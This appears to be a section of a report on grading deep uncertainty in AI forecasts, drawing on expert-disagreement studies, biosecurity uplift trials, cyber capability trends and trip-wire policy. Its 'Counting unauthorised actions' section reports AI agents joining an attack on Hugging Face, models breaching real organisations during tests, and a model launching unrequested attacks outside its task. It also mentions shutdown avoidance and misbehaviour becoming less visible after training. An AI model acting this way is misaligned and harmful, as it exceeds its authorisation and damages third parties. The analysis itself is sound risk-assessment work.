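One sign of deep uncertainty is that changing an uncertain number in a single model, within the range that informed people defend, produces a different kind of future and not just a difference in size. Raising METR's doubling time from 131 to 196 days only delays the same future, but lowering the returns to AI research, *r*, from 1.2 to 0.8 turns an acceleration into a slowdown. Similarly, an AI company that has ordered chips for tenfold growth will go bankrupt if growth is fivefold.

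### Do informed people still disagree?

Disagreement is a sign of deep uncertainty only if it persists after the two sides exchange evidence. One way to test this is to bring them together, have each explain the other's case, and then ask for their forecasts again.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a test of this kind in its 2023 study of experts worried about AI and AI sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant spent 31.

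The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%, which was still about 170 times the sceptics' estimate. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining disagreement, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

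They also looked for events by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the organisers expect one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair. The two groups also wanted different evidence, so a result that persuades one may not persuade the other. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried group cared most about progress in alignment research.

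The study's organisers picked participants because they disagreed, and found the worried ones through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. So the study shows that a disagreement like this can survive discussion, but not how common that is. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the larger 2022 tournament.

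Scholars often fail to converge on ordinary research questions too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of surveyed researchers who had worked with an opponent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. A failed collaboration is therefore only moderate evidence of deep uncertainty.

A stronger sign is that the two groups disagreed about what counts as evidence. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AGI forecasting may be in what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers lack shared standards of evidence. If so, more data may not settle the dispute.

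A reader of the Institute's summary objected that this is a real difference in standards only if the worried group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. Otherwise it might be special pleading. A planner could check by asking both sides to forecast something unrelated with their preferred methods.

### Does the forecast change the outcome?

One sign of deep uncertainty is that the people who will determine the outcome could push it outside a forecast's range if they read and believed the forecast. An analyst can check for this by listing what each of them would do differently. For example, a forecast that AGI is close could hasten or delay its arrival.

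This feedback can also make a forecast more reliable, as it did for Moore's Law, which the American chip industry used as the baseline for its road maps. It can make a warning of catastrophe less accurate, because if people act on the warning in time, the event doesn't happen.

A planner can remove much of the problem by asking for conditional forecasts, such as the risk with a testing programme and the risk without one. Sarma and colleagues recommend such forecasts because they also show what a measure would change.

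### Scoring one number by its pedigree

The six tests grade a question, but a planner may also need to grade a single number. *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2003) added a column to the uncertainty matrix for how well the evidence supports each item. Where more detail is needed, experts score the number's pedigree (where it came from and how well founded it is) from 0 to 4 on each of several criteria.

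The central estimate of *r*, about 1.4, is a suitable number to score. It underlies the forecast that full automation would make software progress ten times as fast after 17 months. The criteria come from a version designed for data on pollution emissions, and the scores are one plausible reading.

| Criterion | What earns 4 points | Score for *r* | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | An exact measure of the quantity | 2 | Published authors stand in for research effort, and they are people, not AI systems |
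| Empirical basis | Controlled experiments and many direct measurements | 2 | The figures are derived from historical records |
| Rigour | Best practice in an established discipline | 2 | Economists know the equation but don't agree that it fits AI research |
| Validation | Comparison with independent measurements over a long period | 1 | Three fields gave overlapping estimates, but nobody has measured *r* when AI does the research |

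The total is 7 out of 16, or 0.44. RIVM/MNP gives a rule for choosing a probability distribution based on this score. Below 0.3, analysts should use a flat distribution between the lowest and highest conceivable values. From 0.3 to 0.7, they should use a triangle that peaks at the most likely value, and above 0.7, a bell curve or another suitable shape. The rule keeps them from using a more detailed distribution than their evidence supports.

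Suppose *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.2, roughly the outer ends of the published intervals. A triangular distribution that peaks at 1.4 gives a 13% chance that *r* is below 1, in which case progress slows down. A stricter expert might score the estimate 1, 2, 1 and 0, which works out to 0.25 and calls for a flat distribution. That distribution raises the chance of a slowdown to 21%.

The score is most useful alongside a measure of how much the number affects the result. A poorly supported number is not a problem if the result barely depends on it. But *r* has modest support and determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, so it is worth funding research on it.

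Pedigree scores apply to the number, not the equation, so they can't show whether a chip shortage would make *r* irrelevant. The rule also requires a highest conceivable value, and nobody can name the last year in which AGI might arrive. A low score mostly reflects the limits of what anyone in the field can know, so it doesn't mean the research was bad.

### False alarms

Uncertainty can be statistical even when the range is wide. Physicists know the exact probability distribution for when a radioactive atom will decay, yet the top of the 90% range for the decay time is 58 times the bottom. According to RIVM/MNP, it is a common mistake to believe that a wide spread means weak evidence.

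Some disagreements disappear when people use the same definition. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it slow only if AI takes decades or centuries to get from human level to superintelligence. A three-year transition could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Before declaring a question deeply uncertain, a planner should give everyone the same written definition and ask the question again.

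Changing the question can also shrink the gap. When the Institute asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%, so a planner who cares about the broader question faces less disagreement. But this agreement is not good evidence that 30% or 40% is right, since nobody has a track record on thousand-year forecasts.

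Finally, deep uncertainty doesn't matter if the same plan is best under every party's view. The hypothetical testing programme nearly met this condition, since it was worthwhile at almost every published estimate of catastrophe risk.

### Exact numbers with little behind them

The opposite mistake is to trust a number because it looks precise, which van der Sluijs and colleagues call pseudo-precision. Software can draw thousands of samples from educated guesses and print the result to several decimal places. The 17-month forecast has the same problem because it comes from a number with a pedigree of 0.44.

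Measured figures can mislead too. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, but researchers found that it correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test during training. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but the trial is a reason to be cautious about staff estimates of how much AI helps them, including Anthropic's fourfold figure.

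A quick way to check a numerical forecast is to halve or double the figure and ask the forecaster what evidence rules out the new one. If nothing does, the planner should treat the original as a rough guess. Making the forecast vaguer doesn't solve the problem, because a forecast can be so vague that nothing could prove it wrong.

### The six questions

In the table, "yes" means that the sign of deep uncertainty is present.

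| Question | Few resolved forecasts | No shared reference class | Rival models diverge | One number changes the kind of future | Disagreement survives discussion | Forecast changes the outcome | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-run trends | Partly | No | After about a year | No | Untested | Slightly | Statistical for 6–12 months, then scenario |
| AGI within ten years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Scenario |
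| Speed of progress after automation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Partly | Scenario |
| Alignment difficulty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Scenario up to human-level AI, then recognised ignorance |
| Probability of catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No models to compare | No models to test | Yes | Yes | Scenario, close to recognised ignorance |
| AI company investment | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Untested | Yes | Statistical for the next quarter, scenario for 1–2 years, recognised ignorance after AGI |

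Only the catastrophe question has had a formal test of whether disagreement survives discussion. For AGI and alignment, the "yes" means that experts who share much of the same evidence still disagree. A single sign can be enough, so planners shouldn't add them up. If rival models fit the past equally well and imply different plans, a good record on short-term forecasts won't help.

The probability of catastrophe is the hardest to place at a single level of uncertainty. No tested model exists, which suggests recognised ignorance. But both groups in the Institute's study could describe how a catastrophe might happen and what evidence would change their minds, so they know enough to write scenarios. The placement is borderline because the evidence they expect by 2030 would close little of the gap between the groups.

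The level of uncertainty about AGI's arrival depends on the period considered. The same sceptics and worried experts, who disagreed widely about catastrophe, gave a 90% and an 88% chance respectively that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Someone planning for the whole century could reasonably use a high probability, but forecasts for the next ten years range from under 20% to over 50%.

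Investment decisions are difficult to classify because a single contract can cover several levels of uncertainty. A sensible rule is to grade a decision by the deepest uncertainty that could change it. If Anthropic could cheaply cancel its post-2030 obligations, uncertainty about those years would hardly matter today. It probably can't cancel most of them, so the decision to sign belongs partly to the deepest level.

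### The objection that the tests are subjective

A planner has to judge which forecasts are of the same kind, which models fit well enough and who counts as informed. Van der Sluijs and colleagues concede that deciding which parts of an uncertainty are statistical is often subjective. A company that dislikes a regulation could therefore call the regulation's benefits deeply uncertain, and a campaigner who supports it could call them well understood.

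The tests can't prevent this, but they break one large judgement into smaller ones that other people can check. For example, the claim that nobody has resolved a forecast like this can be refuted with one example, while the broader claim that a question is deeply uncertain is hard to dispute. RIVM/MNP advises asking several experts to score each number and recording their reasons. If the scores differ, analysts should find out whether the experts belong to competing schools of thought. RIVM/MNP also warns that people tend to score their own institute's numbers too highly, so outsiders should run the process.

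Researchers at the drug company Novartis use a similar table for their models, and Stein, Kearns and colleagues (2020) say in *Cheat sheet for model uncertainty assessment* that thinking carefully about uncertainty is more important than the exact scores. This is easier to accept when the score is used only to direct attention. In the example of *r*, lowering the score by three points raised the chance of a slowdown from 13% to 21%, so a planner using the distribution should try both scores.

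Researchers could also check the six tests against a few hundred forecasts that have come due. People who don't know the results would apply the tests to each forecast, and researchers would then see whether the forecasts with more warning signs turned out worse. This would show whether the signs work on questions that resolve within a few years. It would be less informative about questions like AGI, which have no resolved cases.

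## How questions change level as evidence comes in

The table's placements hold only for the evidence available in late 2026. A planner who reviews a question next year may have to move it to a different level, which could be more or less certain.

### What research can do to a level

Research can lower the level of a question, as people usually expect, for instance by turning a list of scenarios into a probability distribution. It can also leave the level unchanged or, as Walker and colleagues pointed out, make the question more uncertain. The variance formula used earlier for AGI dates implies that evidence shrinks a forecaster's uncertainty on average. A surprising result can still widen the range, and the formula does not cover results the forecaster thought impossible or never considered.

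Over several decades, climate scientists have narrowed, widened and again narrowed their estimated range for climate sensitivity as evidence came in. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a committee chaired by the American meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, using the models of two research groups and its own judgement of their errors. The United Nations climate panel kept that range in its first three assessments, up to 2001. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, then moved it back to 1.5°C in 2013 and gave no best estimate, because different kinds of evidence disagreed. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C.

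After 34 years of research, the range was as wide in 2013 as in 1979, but the level of uncertainty had arguably fallen. Charney's committee gave no probability for its range, whereas the 2013 panel gave at least a two-in-three chance that the true value lay inside it. The range later narrowed, largely because researchers combined studies of clouds and other processes with records of recent warming and ancient climates.

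Scientists can also become more confident while moving away from the truth, as they did with the ozone layer. Climate researchers call this negative learning. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. Chemists improved the reaction rates in their models, and by 1984 the estimate had fallen to 2–4%. The next year, British scientists reported that about a third of the springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had disappeared. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, so the chemists had been improving the parameters of a model with the wrong structure.

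Bayes' rule only moves probability among the explanations already being considered, so experts who apply it can still agree on a wrong one. When a result brings experts closer together, it is therefore worth asking whether the result tested the mechanism or only refined a numerical estimate.

### Help for novices in biology

Until 2025, people could only speculate about whether AI could help an untrained person do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of how well they could troubleshoot experiments. Most participants thought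 AI would not do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

Those forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve at the test, and a second group then overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading AI models, with safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

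In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before they could know it.

| Median forecast of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

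Only 5 of the 76 people without AI finished, and 4 of the 77 with it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, and they calculate that with so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

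They found weaker signs that AI helped. Participants with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and more of them successfully grew cells (69% versus 55%). After seeing the data, the researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

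The trial lowered the level of uncertainty for one question. Before it, experts argued from general principles about whether the need for hands-on skill would stop a novice. The trial gave them a measured rate for novices working alone and a wide interval for how much mid-2025 models changed that rate.

The forecasters may have relied too heavily on the trial's result. Parry and colleagues told them the result and asked what a repeat with 2026 models would find. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only five successes would fall in that range. The range shows how much the forecasters differed, and each may have been less sure than it suggests. But such close agreement after one small trial of older models looks more like anchoring on its result than like knowledge.

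The agreement is also fragile because the trial quickly became outdated. According to METR (2026), four new leading models came out while it was running. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect, but nobody appears to have published one yet. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

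Other studies show much larger effects on work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the laboratory trial with the computer-based study, suggests that AI may help far more with planning lab work than with carrying it out.

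The forecasts about the epidemic itself hardly changed. Among the 65 people who answered both of Parry and colleagues' surveys, the median estimate for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The starting figure of 0.3% matches the first panel's baseline, although AI had by then met the condition that panel had expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a forecast of the form "if this happens, the risk will be five times higher" may be a poor guide to what people believe once it has happened.

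### Cyber capability

More measurement has made AI's cyber capabilities harder to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons much as METR does, but it uses an 80% success rate and tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in test systems. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

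A doubling time of eight months means growth of 2.8 times a year, and 4.7 months means 5.9 times. The February estimate looked stable because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But like METR's resampling, that check can't detect a change in the trend, and the next two models may reflect such a change. AISI does not know whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. A planner who could use one growth rate in February therefore had at least two scenarios to consider by May.

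AISI's test is also running out of tasks that are hard enough, as METR's suite of software tasks did. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. It also ran simulated attacks on two small company networks with no active defenders. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attacks on both networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. How these abilities would carry over to defended networks remains unknown.

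Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. On 1 September, according to Axios, the company declared Astra its first model to reach that level.

"Cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, though it sounds like a low one. Suppose a model at the Critical level would pass a certain test 95% of the time and a weaker model would pass it half the time. If the company starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that its model is at the Critical level, a failed test cuts that to about 1%, and the company can reasonably rule it out. A pass raises it only to 17%. If the company had started at 60%, a pass would raise it to 74%. The company could say "cannot rule out" at either 17% or 74%, so an outsider learns only that the tests no longer give reassurance.

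This was scenario uncertainty with two scenarios. Because it concerned a model that already existed, more testing could reduce it, and OpenAI had an answer 25 days later. Testing Astra doesn't settle whether the next model will be far beyond Critical or what an attacker could do with it.

### Counting unauthorised actions

Until 2026, people who worried that AI agents would act against their instructions had mostly imaginary examples, like the factory scheduler that waits to take over more computers. That year, they got real incidents they could count. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July, during an evaluation. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident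 in September.

Researchers have also measured how often models carry out attacks that nobody requested on targets outside their task. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

These figures establish that current agents sometimes do such things, which rules out any argument that assumes they never do. They are much weaker evidence of how often agents do them. Of the 1,200 agents, 58% took part, and if they had decided independently, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But they were copies of the same technology and in contact with one another, so the sample is closer to one observation than to 1,200.

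The incidents also don't provide a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many evaluations ran without trouble or how many incidents went unnoticed. AISI's simulation does provide a rate, but only for one scenario with the safeguards off. The rate is presumably lower for customers using the released version, but nobody can say by how much.

Counts of this kind are least informative about future systems. Developers will train against the behaviour they have found, so the next model may do it less often, or less visibly. A good result would be hard to interpret for the reasons that apply to alignment audits, and also because a limited number of tests can miss rare misbehaviour. If a new model misbehaves in none of 300 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 10,000 cases.

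### How a question splits

In each of these cases, evidence divided the question into two parts that now have different levels.

| Question | What tests have measured | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices in biology | Success rates in the laboratory and at the computer, with the models tested | Laboratory results with 2026 models, and with tools built on top of them |
| Cyber capability | Short tasks and small undefended networks | The growth rate from here, and attacks on defended networks |
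| Unauthorised actions | That they happen, and how often in one simulation | Rates in normal use, and the behaviour of later systems |

Once part of a question has been measured, that part tends to have statistical uncertainty, sometimes with wide error bars. The rest stays at its earlier level of uncertainty, because no amount of data about today's systems can show how later ones will relate to them. The takeoff question would split this way if companies ran the proposed experiments on teams of AI agents. The alignment question has already begun to split, because automated researchers can now fix faults that people know how to measure.

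The systems that count as "today's" also change. The trial's measurements still accurately describe the models of mid-2025, but companies have replaced those models, so a question that was settled for a few months is open again. Some of the evidence remains useful because, as METR points out, later trials can use the success rate of novices without AI as a baseline.

Measuring one part of a risk can also leave the overall estimate very uncertain. Suppose a disaster requires three things to happen, and experts know the probability of each only to within a factor of ten. Their estimates of the disaster's probability then span a factor of 1,000. If a study measures one of the three exactly, the estimates still span a factor of 100. The biology trial did not cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, or anyone's intentions, which may be partly why its surprising result moved the estimate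 of epidemic risk so little.

### Indicators and trip wires

Planners who expect questions to change level need to know what to watch. Sarma and colleagues propose five groups of indicators and chose each group because it bears on one of the disputes behind AGI forecasts.

| Indicator | What to watch | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Tests of reasoning on problems unlike the training data | Whether current methods can reach AGI |
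| Automation of AI research | The share of research tasks that AI does, and whether it opens new directions | Takeoff speed |
| Economic utility | Productivity at different skill levels, adoption beyond pilot projects, national statistics | How quickly ability turns into economic change |
| Computing investment | The cost of training runs, and whether ability still rises with it | Whether larger systems bring diminishing returns |
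| Sensitive capabilities | Government tests in cyber security, biosecurity and autonomous operations | Whether knowledge has become practical ability |

The report's table lists the current status of each item, but such assessments age quickly. In early 2026, the report described AI systems as having broad knowledge of sensitive subjects but limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. By May, an AI model had completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

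Different policies call for different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what a system can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for observed effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to create the funding and training places years earlier.

The warning against automatic trip wires rests on three difficulties. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what it means when a system crosses one, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. OpenAI's release of Astra illustrates the third. Two days after declaring that the model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework, the company began releasing it to selected customers, with access to its strongest cyber abilities restricted. Someone who had read the word "Critical" a year earlier might have expected the company to withhold the model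 altogether.

Without any trip wires, however, companies have an incentive to play down each threshold once they reach it, and officials can go along with them. A modest compromise is to make the review automatic but leave the response open. For example, a government could commit to publishing a reassessment within 30 days of a specified test result, which would at least force officials to explain their decision.

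OpenAI's August statement suggests acting earlier. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls while it still could not say whether the model was at the Critical level. A rule that applies as soon as tests can no longer rule out a danger will sometimes impose controls on a harmless system. But nobody has to prove the danger first, and proof may come only after the danger has arrived.

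### When evidence is worth waiting for

Evidence has value for a decision only if it can arrive before the decision and could change it. Economists call the expected gain from the evidence the value of information, and a short calculation with invented costs shows how easily this value can be zero.

Suppose an AI company must decide whether to build a safeguard for $20 million. If its model helps novices do dangerous work, going without the safeguard will cause $100 million of harm. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that it does. Going without the safeguard would then cause $30 million of harm on average, so the company should build it, as it should whenever the chance is above 20%.

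Now suppose the company could first run a trial as sensitive as the one by Hong and colleagues, with a 36% chance of detecting the help if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the trial finds an effect, the probability that the help is real rises to 76%. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to 22%. The company builds in either case, so the trial would provide relevant evidence but have no value for this decision.

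A more sensitive trial could be worth running. Hong and colleagues estimate that theirs had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. If real help would triple the odds, a trial that finds nothing lowers the probability that the help is real to 11%, and the company can skip the safeguard. The average cost falls from $20 million to about $13.2 million, a saving of $6.8 million before paying for the trial. The real trial cost $1.9 million according to METR, which would leave a net saving of $4.9 million.

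That assumes the company can wait for free. If each month of waiting adds $10 million of harm when the help is real, waiting costs $3 million a month on average and cancels the gain in less than two months. The participants in the real trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and a team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year.

METR therefore recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, and that researchers run new trials about every six months, alongside quicker tests that companies can run on each model. The company in the example would build the safeguard now and use later results to decide whether to loosen or tighten it. This works only for releases that a company can partly reverse. If it publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't add a safeguard to the copies people already have, and later trial results can inform only the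 decision about the next model.
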